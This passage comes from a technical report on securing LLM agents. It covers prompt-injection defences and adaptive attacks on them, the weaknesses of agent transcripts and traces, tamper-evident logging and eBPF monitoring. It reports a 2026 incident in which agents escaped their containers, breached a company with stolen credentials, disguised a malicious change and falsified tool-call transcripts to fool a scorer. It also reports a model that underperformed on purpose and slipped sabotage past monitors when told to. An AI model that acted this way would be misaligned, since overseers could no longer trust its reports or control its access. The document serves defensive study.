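| Progent, GPT-4o | Permitted tools and arguments | From 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same as undefended | Model calls to write and update rules; approval for 6% of changes |
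| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | Permitted tools and arguments | From 25.8% to 4.2% | 27.1%, against 45.2% undefended | About 15 times the model calls |
| ACE | The plan, and each tool's permissions | 0 of 1,054 | 75.2% | Model calls for planning and matching |

Progent is the easiest of the four to add to an existing agent. It can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools without any change to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent. CaMeL and FIDES require developers to replace the agent's planner.

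### Trained resistance and injection classifiers

Developers can also train the model to ignore hidden instructions, or add a classifier, a separate model that screens text for injections before the agent reads it. Neither method limits the agent's calls in advance. Both are easier to deploy because nobody has to label data or write rules. They also let the agent act on what it reads, which makes them attractive for tasks such as "do what this email asks" that FIDES often blocks.

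Injection detectors make mistakes, and an attacker can search for text that causes one. Shi, He and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDojo and found that they missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In adaptive testing, the attacker responds to the defence, usually by trying an injection, observing the result and revising the text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested.

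Rules that limit the agent's actions have done better, although researchers have tested them less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and five models against an automated attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a classifier called PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, but only Progent did so against the adaptive attacker.

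Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user relied on the document to specify the action. Alice can therefore reduce her risk by naming both the action and the recipient, although this makes the agent less convenient.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with their own adaptive attack that disguised the malicious call as a routine, authorised step. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The disguise may have made the injection less persuasive to the agent. Their study is small and has not passed peer review, and they work for a company that develops security tools for agents. The result agrees with AutoDojo's, but it is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a more determined attacker.

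Defenders have responded to these findings in several ways. OpenAI, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Others treat training as one layer among several. When Shi, He and colleagues added Progent to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the share of successful attacks fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Advocates of fixed rules argue that adaptive attacks threaten rules less than classifiers. Rewording an injection may fool a classifier, but an attacker facing a rule has to reach their goal through calls it allows or corrupt the process that writes it.

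This argument is convincing when an attacker changes the recipient, because the rule can specify the right address. It is weaker when an attacker can do harm using only calls that Alice's rules permit, such as by getting Bob to read a false summary.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o or similar models, which followed far more injections than the best current models do. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of single attempts in Anthropic's test, so giving up a third of tasks for extra protection would often not be worthwhile. It can be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, especially since *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks still work on frontier models.

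### What happens when the attacker controls the checker

All these results assume that the checker works correctly. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the runtime or the defence. In the ACE paper, Li and colleagues exclude attacks that escape from a container. These assumptions are reasonable for research on prompt injection, but they limit the results to attackers who control what the agent reads or, in ACE's case, one of its tools.

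The next table covers attacker levels 1 to 3 in the usual arrangement, in which the checker runs on the host under Alice's account.

| Defence | Level 1: text only | Level 2: code with the agent's rights | Level 3: the host's kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained resistance and classifiers | Usually work, with some failures | Fail, because the code can act without the model | Fail |
| CaMeL, FIDES and Progent | Work within their rules | Fail, because the code can change the checker or go around it | Fail |
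| ACE | Works within its rules | Works against code confined to one tool's container | Fails |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Still limits the damage, unless the code escapes | Fails if the host's kernel enforces it |

At level 2, the attacker may be able to bypass the checker without tampering with it. If Alice's account can start the mail program, the attacker's code can start it too, without sending a tool call through CaMeL or Progent. A sandbox still applies because the kernel enforces it. Even against a level 3 attacker, limits imposed from outside the host can hold. For example, a hypervisor or a separate network gateway can block all traffic except to one server.

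At level 4, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can change any checker inside the virtual machine, and one who controls the mail server can redirect the email after it has passed, without changing the checker.

A compromised package can also corrupt the limits. If the privileged model's plan passes through a malicious copy of a library such as LiteLLM, the library could replace Bob's address before CaMeL receives the plan. CaMeL would treat the new address as part of a trusted plan and allow the email. The same library could alter Progent's initial rules.

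A plan made in advance can still be useful after the host is compromised if a copy was sent off the host before the attack. A monitor can check the calls it later observes against that copy for missing, extra or reordered steps. CaMeL and ACE produce suitable plans, which include the conditions for running each branch. Progent's rules specify which calls are permitted but not their order, and FIDES has no complete plan to save because its model chooses each step during the task.

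## What agents and their runtimes report about themselves

A defender needs a record of an agent's actions to compare them with a saved plan. The most convenient records are self-reports, which the agent or its runtime produces. The table lists four kinds.

| Self-report | What writes it | When | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final summary | The model | After the last tool call | Any step the model does not mention |
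| Visible reasoning | The model | Before a tool call or reply | Anything the model works out without writing it down, and any change to a request after the model has sent it |
| Transcript of tool calls | The runtime | When it sends a call and when it receives the result | What a program does besides returning its output, or afterwards |
| Structured trace | Tracing code, usually inside the runtime's own process | At the start and end of each traced operation | Full arguments and messages, depending on the settings, and any operation the tracing code does not cover |

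### Final summaries and transcripts

Alice will usually read only the closing message, which can be wrong simply because a tool gave the model a false result.

A model can also describe its actions misleadingly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as temporary network diagnostics. METR also found that many of the agents stopped abruptly at the same time, probably before they could submit a final answer. A run that ends this way may have no closing message.

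The transcript is more detailed, but for each call it contains only the request and what the tool returned. Suppose Alice's agent has a shell tool and runs a script that starts a second program in the background, prints "done" and exits. The transcript will contain the command and the word "done". If the second program uploads the document ten minutes later, the transcript will not show it. Some of the OpenAI agents similarly left behind programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended.

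Transcripts can have accidental gaps too. METR found that most of the transcripts it reviewed lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the containers the tools ran in sometimes reset. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Without reliable times, it is hard to match an entry in a transcript with a line in another computer's log.

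### Structured traces

A structured trace divides a run into spans, each recording one timed operation, such as a call to the model. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the client program that calls the model records the span, even when the model runs on someone else's servers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the model's output messages and the developer's standing instructions opt-in, so a trace can follow the standard without containing either.

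AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that adds tracing without changes to the agent's code. It replaces the agent's public methods, the functions that other code can call, with wrappers. If SendEmail were one of these methods, its wrapper would work as follows:

1. It writes a "start" event with the method's name, the time and a summary of the arguments.
2. It runs the original method.
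3. It writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the method failed.
4. It passes the result or the error back to the agent.

If the model's reply contains a marked reasoning section, the wrapper stores the section as a separate event. The package can also modify common Python libraries so that they record web requests and database queries.

What the summaries include affects whether a hijack can be detected. AlSayyad and colleagues give the number of arguments and the type of result as examples of what an event contains. If the events for SendEmail contained only these, an email to Bob and an email to an attacker would look identical.

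The package writes events to local files and can also export them to an OpenTelemetry server. If the export fails, it falls back to the local files and the agent keeps working. This is sensible for debugging, but an attacker who blocks the connection can leave the only copy on the host. The package also exports events in batches, so the most recent ones may not have left the host when an attacker takes over. AlSayyad and colleagues call the files append-only, meaning that the tracing code only adds lines to them. They describe nothing that would stop another program with the same rights from deleting a file, and they report no tests against an attacker.

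LangSmith, LangChain's commercial tracing service, also relies on code in the developer's program to send it data. A level 2 attacker may be unable to reach the data LangSmith has stored, but can still change what the program sends after the compromise.

### Falsified transcripts in July 2026

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the incident. At least 96 of these, or roughly 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so the transcript did not match what the machine had run or returned. All the cases METR found were small tests. In one, the transcript showed a different word as the output of a command that should have printed "REAL".

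No outsider had hijacked these agents. Their reasoning showed they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating, although METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. The agents first had to break out of their containers, so the falsification required more access than OpenAI had meant to give them. An outside attacker with the same access could presumably do the same.

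The true number of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat higher. METR's search missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and subtle changes would be harder to find than obvious tests. But if any agent had gone much further, METR would have expected to see some cases of intermediate size, and it saw none.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had misled it.

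In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs. But it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors.

Whether the two claims conflict depends on which records OpenAI means. The agents could edit some log files inside their own containers, and often did. METR says these edits did not affect the transcripts it received, because a different mechanism wrote those. It also found no case of an agent changing a transcript entry after the system recorded it, though it could not rule this out. If OpenAI's statement is about local files or later edits, both claims can be true.

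The falsified tool calls are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, because they appear in the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR. METR guesses that a scorer, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these. If OpenAI's monitors read them too, the statement is wrong about at least 96 runs, unless "affected" means that the falsification changed a score or a monitor's verdict. OpenAI may also have been describing other attempts, since the methods it lists just before the statement do not include substituting one tool call for another. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

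OpenAI could settle the question by identifying which component writes the logs that its graders and monitors read, then comparing those logs with METR's transcripts for the 96 runs. For now, METR's claim is better supported because it includes a count and examples, while OpenAI's is a single sentence with neither.

The falsified calls also show that storing transcripts somewhere safe doesn't guarantee their accuracy. As far as METR could tell, the agents never managed to edit the stored entries, but some were false because the output was already false when the logging system received it.

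### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Some providers show customers only a summary of it. The full text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI reports that the models in the July incident wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the evaluator.

METR also found that agents that worked hard to falsify their tool calls made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though anybody with the full transcript could read it. METR is not sure why, but one explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to treat that text as something a scorer would check.

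These explicit cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often an agent tampered without mentioning it. The investigators searched transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and attempts are easiest to find when the agent explains them.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning and tool calls to more of its training and test runs. It says that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is retrospective, and OpenAI expanded the monitor after it knew what had happened. The report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. A page is also useful only if staff act on it. In June, responders investigated an alert about similar activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

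Reasoning text should be most useful for detecting workflow hijacking by a level 1 attacker. If a document instructs Alice's agent to send a copy to a stranger, the model may write that it is following the document's instructions, because it takes them as legitimate and has no reason to conceal them. Reasoning text is much less useful when a compromised package changes the address after the model has replied, because the text would mention only Bob.

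### Newer models may reveal less

A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has more control over what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

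*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, quotes a measurement of this control. Astra controlled its reasoning 60.9% of the time when the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

The system card compares a reasoning-only monitor, an action-only monitor, and a full-context monitor that sees both. When Astra was doing something wrong and knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes shortened that reasoning, which made the reasoning-only monitor less effective. According to the commentary, action-only monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

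An OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary says full-context monitors still work reliably. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Both could be true if monitorability fell from a high level.

OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test, Astra had to solve a secret maths problem alongside its main task, and a full-context monitor that was looking for such problems caught it every time. The risk may therefore be greatest for actions that take little thought, such as adding a second recipient to an email.

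Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. An attacker could put the same instruction in a poisoned document, although OpenAI also reports that Astra is much more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is little independent evidence, and the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to complete its tests of Astra's monitorability on agent tasks.

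OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, but the commentary argues that the drop is too large for that alone. Another possible cause is a change in the model's architecture that lets it do more processing before it writes anything, though OpenAI says this had little effect. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. If they do, reasoning text will become weaker evidence, and monitors will depend more on records of actions, which the July agents had learned to falsify.

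### Where self-reports are useful

Self-reports are often the only evidence of an agent's intent. METR used analysis agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to these classifications, 97 were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it. Network logs could have shown that these agents contacted Hugging Face, but not why. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the exact figure is uncertain.

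Traces are also useful for debugging. Suppose Alice's summary was meant for Bob, but the mail server's log shows that it went to a stranger. If the trace shows that the agent took the address from the staff directory, the directory may contain a false entry. If the model's output contained Bob's address and the mail program received a different one, something between them changed it.

An agent's voluntary admission that it is cheating deserves more weight than a transcript with nothing suspicious in it. The agent usually has no reason to make the admission up, while a clean transcript could come from an honest run or a well-hidden hijack. A level 2 attacker can also forge admissions in a local transcript, perhaps to blame the model for a theft, so the defender still needs to check them against a record kept elsewhere.

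METR could make one such check because the July agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI had saved a copy of it. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But other agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy. METR thought these agents were unlikely to have altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

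## System logs and tamper-evident logging

The operating system can record an agent's activity without relying on the agent's runtime. Programs write some log entries, such as a mail program's record that it delivered a message. The kernel can also keep an audit log of the system calls that programs make. Mishra and Sekar point out in *Sealing the Window* that application logs cover only the actions a developer thought relevant, and that an attacker with shell access can run malware that writes no application log. The kernel's audit log can still record the system calls that such malware makes.

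Every audit entry is created on the host, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel can delete or rewrite it until a copy reaches somewhere safe. Tamper-evident logging uses cryptography to reveal such changes.

### From system call to remote collector

On Linux, the standard audit program is auditd. The table follows one entry from the moment SendEmail starts the mail program.

| Stage | What happens | How the entry can disappear or change |
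| --- | --- | --- |
| System call | The mail program's `execve` call reaches the kernel, which compares it with the audit rules | The rules may not cover this call |
| Audit record | The kernel writes a text entry with the time, process, user and arguments | An attacker who controls the kernel can suppress or falsify it |
| Queue | The entry waits in the kernel's memory | The queue can overflow, or an attacker who controls the kernel can delete the entry |
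| Disk | auditd collects the entry and writes it to a file | Root can stop auditd or edit the file |
| Remote collector | The host sends a copy to another machine | A network fault can delay the copy, and root can stop the host sending any more |

Recording every system call would slow the machine, so administrators usually record only some. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee et al., 2023) found that existing audit systems were so inefficient that they failed to log the vast majority of attack events.

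Logs also lose entries when the machine is busy. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured losses of 31% to 98% in existing systems under heavy load. Mishra and Sekar note that an attacker without root access could overload the machine to make it drop entries about the attack. Administrators can set auditd to make programs wait when its queue is full, which saves the entries but slows the programs.

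The tamper window is the delay between an event and the safe storage of its log entry. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can gain root access and remove the evidence from memory before the logger saves it. *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) reports that this attack broke every Linux logging system of the time except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues had designed to resist it.

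Mishra and Sekar compared the tamper window with the time an attacker needs to gain root and stop the logger. The three fastest of 15 recent exploits that give an ordinary user root access took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to do both. Under heavy load, auditd's tamper window was between 1 and 10 seconds, so an attacker using any of the three could erase all log records of the break-in.

### Linking entries into a provenance graph

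Unlike a list of log entries, a provenance graph shows which event led to which. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each system call adds an arrow from one node to another. Gan and colleagues cite HOLMES and Unicorn as examples. Researchers developed this approach largely to find advanced persistent threats, which are intrusions that stay hidden for weeks or months.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give an example that involves an agent. A compromised agent writes a malicious script and adds it to the machine's schedule, then exits. An hour later, the system's scheduling program, cron, runs the script, which connects to the attacker's server. The agent's trace contains only the installation, and the agent did not start the process that made the connection. A provenance graph can still link the two through the files:

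```
agent → script and schedule → cron → shell → attacker's server
```

Building this chain requires a log that records file reads and writes as well as program starts. The log must also order events correctly and identify each file and process unambiguously. Process numbers alone are not enough because Linux reuses them. If the entry for the write to the schedule is missing, the graph stops at cron and the agent looks uninvolved. File operations are among the most frequent events on a computer, so the entries the graph depends on also require the most resources to keep.

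Even a complete graph may not explain why the agent acted. Bao and colleagues note that system-level provenance treats a whole agent session as one node, so it cannot show which exchange with the model led to the script. Another problem is dependency explosion, in which almost everything appears to depend on everything else. If Alice's agent reads ten documents and then sends an email, the graph links all ten to the email. AgentLoupe tries to narrow the set of links by labeling each exchange with the model separately, but Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

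### Hash chains and evolving keys

A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same output or work backwards from the output to the input. If *m*ᵢ is entry number *i* and || means "joined to", a hash chain gives each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *m*ᵢ).

Each value depends on every entry so far. If somebody changes entry 400, *h*₄₀₀ and all later values change, and anyone with a genuine copy of a later value can detect the edit.

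However, the formula contains no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite the file can change entry 400 and recalculate everything after it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defence for robots controlled by language models, notes that a chain alone does not stop an attacker from deleting the log or replacing it with a new chain.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined the chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The host and a separate trusted machine both start with the key *k*₁. For each entry, the host then does the following:

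1. It calculates *h*ᵢ from the entry and the previous value.
2. It calculates a tag, MAC(*k*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ), and stores the tag with the entry. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that only somebody with the key can produce.
3. It calculates the next key, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ).
4. It erases *k*ᵢ.

An attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds *k*₁₀₀₁ in memory. They can calculate every later key, but cannot reverse *H* to recover an earlier one, so they cannot forge tags for entries 1 to 1,000. This property is called forward integrity. The trusted machine kept *k*₁, so it can calculate all the keys and check the tags. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each entry with a key derived from *k*ᵢ, so the attacker cannot read the old entries either.

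The protection depends on step 4, because an attacker who takes control between steps 2 and 4 learns the key for the latest entry and can change that entry. Mishra and Sekar also found that copies of old keys could occasionally survive when Linux moves data around in memory, although they consider the risk small.

### Cut-off tails, checkpoints and trees

An attacker can delete the last 100 entries of a 1,000-entry log, and the remaining 900 will still form a valid log with correct tags. Schneier and Kelsey's method prevents this by adding a final entry when the log is closed, but a log still in use doesn't have one yet.

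To detect that a log has been cut short, a verifier needs separate evidence of how long it was. The host can provide this by regularly sending a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the latest hash, to a machine the attacker does not control. If the log later has fewer entries than its last checkpoint recorded, some are missing.

Another defence is to keep one running tag that covers the whole log, as Zhao and colleagues do in their logging system, Nitro. The host overwrites the tag with each new entry, so an attacker who shortens the log would need an old copy of the tag to match. KennyLoggings stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries, which gives the attacker such a copy, but Nitro encrypts the tags it stores.

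Checking one entry against a checkpoint is slow with a hash chain, because the verifier has to process every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach addressed this with a hash tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The system hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, and repeats this until one hash, the root, covers the whole log.

In a log of eight entries, someone who has the root and entry 3 needs three more hashes to confirm that the entry is in the log: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. For *n* entries, the proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Crosby and Wallach's tree also gives short proofs of consistency, which show that a new version of the log contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public record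 of the certificates that identify websites, uses hash trees at internet scale.

A tree makes checking faster but doesn't remove the need for checkpoints. Somebody still has to hold a genuine root from outside the host.

### A compromise at entry 1,000

Suppose Alice's computer writes ten audit entries a second and sends a checkpoint every 60 seconds. The first checkpoint covers entries 1 to 600. At 100 seconds, just after the computer has written entry 1,000 and replaced the key, an attacker gains control of the kernel. The next checkpoint is due at 120 seconds.

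| Entries | Hash chain with checkpoints | Evolving keys with checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 600 | The attacker can delete them, but the verifier will detect any change or deletion | Same |
| 601 to 1,000 | The attacker can rewrite or delete them without detection | The attacker can delete them but cannot forge replacements |
| 1,001 onwards | The attacker can write anything | The attacker can write anything |

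With the plain chain, the attacker can rewrite entries 601 to 1,000, recalculate the hashes and send a normal-looking checkpoint at 120 seconds. The verifier will find that the log matches both checkpoints.

Evolving keys prevent an attacker from rewriting old log entries undetected. If the attacker deletes entries 601 to 1,000 and continues from 1,001, the verifier will detect the gap. The attacker cannot fill it, because the replacement entries would need keys that no longer exist. They could instead cut the log at entry 990, stop sending checkpoints and make it look as if the computer had crashed. A real crash can also leave a log incomplete, and *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) lists false alarms after ordinary crashes as a common weakness of tamper-evident systems.

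Neither method helps from entry 1,001 onwards. The attacker might send Alice's document to a stranger's server and write an entry showing a connection to the company's mail server. They calculate the tag with *k*₁₀₀₁, and the trusted machine calculates the same key and finds that the tag is correct. The tag shows only that the writer had the current key, so the trusted machine can't use it to detect that the entry is false.

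If the checkpoints contain only hashes, the attacker can still destroy entries 1 to 600, and the verifier will know only that they once existed. Sending the entries themselves would preserve them. More frequent checkpoints would shrink the exposed middle group, which matters more on a busy machine. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, the database program memcached generated 487,000 entries a second. At that rate, about 29 million entries would accumulate between checkpoints a minute apart.

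### The cost of signing each entry in time

The example also assumes that the host tags each entry as soon as the event happens. If an entry first waits in a queue, an attacker who gains root access can change it before it has a tag.

KennyLoggings and a faster alternative, QuickLog2, calculate the tags inside the kernel to avoid this delay. Their developers reported slowdowns of around 10%. Mishra and Sekar reproduced similar figures with the original, lighter workloads, but under heavier loads they measured slowdowns of 500% or more on one processor core and about 3,000% on eight. The cores had to take turns calculating tags, so adding cores made the slowdown worse. Both systems also work only with certain old versions of Linux.

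Nitro avoids the queue by letting each core sign its own entries. It runs as an eBPF program, so it needs no changes to the kernel's code. Zhao and colleagues found that it performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more realistic ones, with almost no lost entries.

Lost entries can also disrupt verification. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 use the next key in a sequence for each entry, so one dropped entry makes every later one fail the check. Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, ties each key to an entry's sequence number instead. The verifier can then check the entries after a gap, and the administrator can decide whether the gap looks like an attack or an overload.

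### Storage the host cannot rewrite

Cryptography can reveal that log entries are missing but cannot restore them. Schneier and Kelsey said that preventing deletion requires hardware that can only add data, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The modern equivalent is usually a remote server that lets the host add entries but not change or remove them. WinSeal sends its entries to such a server over an encrypted connection. Its tamper window was typically between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds and always under 10, shorter than most of the exploits Mishra and Sekar timed. The window depends on the network and can grow to minutes during an outage, when entries accumulate on the host, so WinSeal can also tag each entry.

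*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) objects that remote logging can shift the problem to another machine. Remote logging still helps if the log server does little else and has its own administrators, because the attacker then has to break into a second, better protected machine. It helps much less if one password, or one cloud key of the kind the LiteLLM attackers looked for, gives access to both machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

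Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog for computers without a reliable network connection, such as laptops at home. It sends log entries over USB to a small separate computer that overwrites or deletes them only if the administrator sends an authenticated command. The prototype used $120 of off-the-shelf parts.

Waiting for the device after every system call would be too slow, so HardLog divides the calls it records into two groups. The 11 critical calls start, copy or trace programs or change permissions, and attackers often use them to take control. Before one of these runs, HardLog sends all pending log entries to the device and waits for confirmation. The other 33 calls, such as reading a file or sending data, run immediately, and their entries follow within 15 milliseconds.

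This limit comes from the time needed to empty the host's buffer. An entry that arrives just after a transfer starts has to wait for that transfer and then its own. If one transfer takes at most *t* and other delays add *c*, the longest wait is 2*t* + *c*. For a 1 MB buffer, *t* was about 6 milliseconds.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a 15-millisecond delay is short enough because attacks usually take hundreds of milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar's three exploits took 15 milliseconds or less, which weakens this argument. HardLog would still save the entries up to the last critical call, and most real attacks include such a call. An attack that used only other calls might erase the log entries from its last few milliseconds, and HardLog has no tags to reveal the loss.

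| System | Where entries go | Longest delay | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| auditd | The host's own disk | About 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load | 9.5% (Ahmad and colleagues); 40% to 350% (Mishra and Sekar) |
| HardLog | A separate device | None for critical calls, 15 milliseconds for others | 6.3% |
| WinSeal | A remote server | Under 10 milliseconds with a working network | 9.5%, or 15% with tags |

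The two figures for auditd show how much the slowdown depends on the workload, so we cannot tell from the table whether HardLog or WinSeal is faster. HardLog's slowdown also varied widely around its average. It was 48% for the database program Redis, although auditd's was 64%. WinSeal is easier to adopt because it runs on ordinary Linux machines, whereas HardLog needs the extra device and changes to the kernel's audit system. The prototype code that Ahmad and colleagues published has been read-only since August 2025.

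The administrator's connection to the HardLog device passes through the host, so an attacker who controls the host can cut it, but the log entries stay on the device until somebody recovers the machine. Ahmad and colleagues disregard any entries from after the compromise because the host may have falsified them.

### Tamper-evident logs for agents

Schneier and Kelsey suggested in 1998 that mobile software agents could use their method. Several systems from 2026 apply similar methods to LLM agents, but record tool calls and decisions instead of system calls. Their log entries can include the recipient of an email, which an audit log of system calls would normally lack.

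*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service, separate from the agent's host, that decides whether an agent may use a tool and adds each decision to a hash chain. Someone with full access to the service's database could still rewrite the entire chain, so the operator can copy the latest hash to storage that does not allow changes. NovaFabric seals the record of a complete agent session with a digital signature and a trusted timestamp, then adds it to a hash tree.

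How often to send a hash elsewhere depends on what the agent does. *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending one after every privileged action when the risk is high, and once per mission for a low-risk simulation.

Where to publish a log's hashes depends on who might dispute the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail protects its logs with hashes, but users still have to trust Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. It proposes a public blockchain instead, as does *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. A blockchain makes it hard for any one company to withdraw a published hash, but it doesn't ensure that the original log entry was true.

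Permanent logs can also conflict with privacy, since an agent's records may contain personal messages or confidential files. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* would keep sensitive records off the blockchain and publish only their hashes. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and later deletes it, but keeps its hash so that the chain remains verifiable.

None of this helps if the agent's runtime leaves out an action or reports a false one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a runtime kept of its own actions. The runtime's hash chain flagged none, while a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is expected because a hash chain covers only the entries it receives. A hash chain would also have accepted the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified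 in July 2026.

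## Monitoring agents in the kernel with eBPF

An eBPF monitor records an agent's actions outside the runtime, so a false entry in the runtime's log does not affect its records. An audit log has the same advantage, but an eBPF monitor can also read the messages between the runtime and the model. A defender can then compare the action the model requested with the one the host carried out. The monitor still runs on the host, so its records are only as reliable as the kernel.

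### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

Linux developers often shorten eBPF to BPF. A monitor built with it has small programs that run inside the kernel and an ordinary program in user space, which means everything outside the kernel. They work together as follows:

1. A developer writes the kernel program, usually in a restricted form of C, and compiles it into bytecode, a set of simple instructions that the kernel can check.
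2. The user-space program adapts the bytecode to the running kernel, because the layout of kernel data differs between versions. It also creates maps, which are areas of memory where the kernel program stores data.
3. The user-space program submits the bytecode through the `bpf` system call. For a monitor of this kind, the kernel requires root or specific rights such as `CAP_BPF`.
4. The verifier, which is part of the kernel, rejects any program that could access memory unsafely, run forever or use too many resources.
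5. The user-space program attaches the approved program to a hook, a point in other code where the kernel will run it.
6. Whenever execution reaches the hook, the program runs and can write an event to a ring buffer, a queue in memory that the user-space program reads.

Agent monitors use three kinds of hook. Tracepoints are fixed places that kernel developers provide, such as the point where a new program starts. Kprobes can attach to most kernel functions, and uprobes attach to functions in ordinary programs and libraries.

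The verifier protects the kernel from a faulty monitor. It does not protect the monitor from somebody who controls the kernel.

### How AgentSight links prompts to actions

SendEmail makes much the same system calls whoever receives the email. AgentSight also captures the model's messages to try to close this semantic gap.

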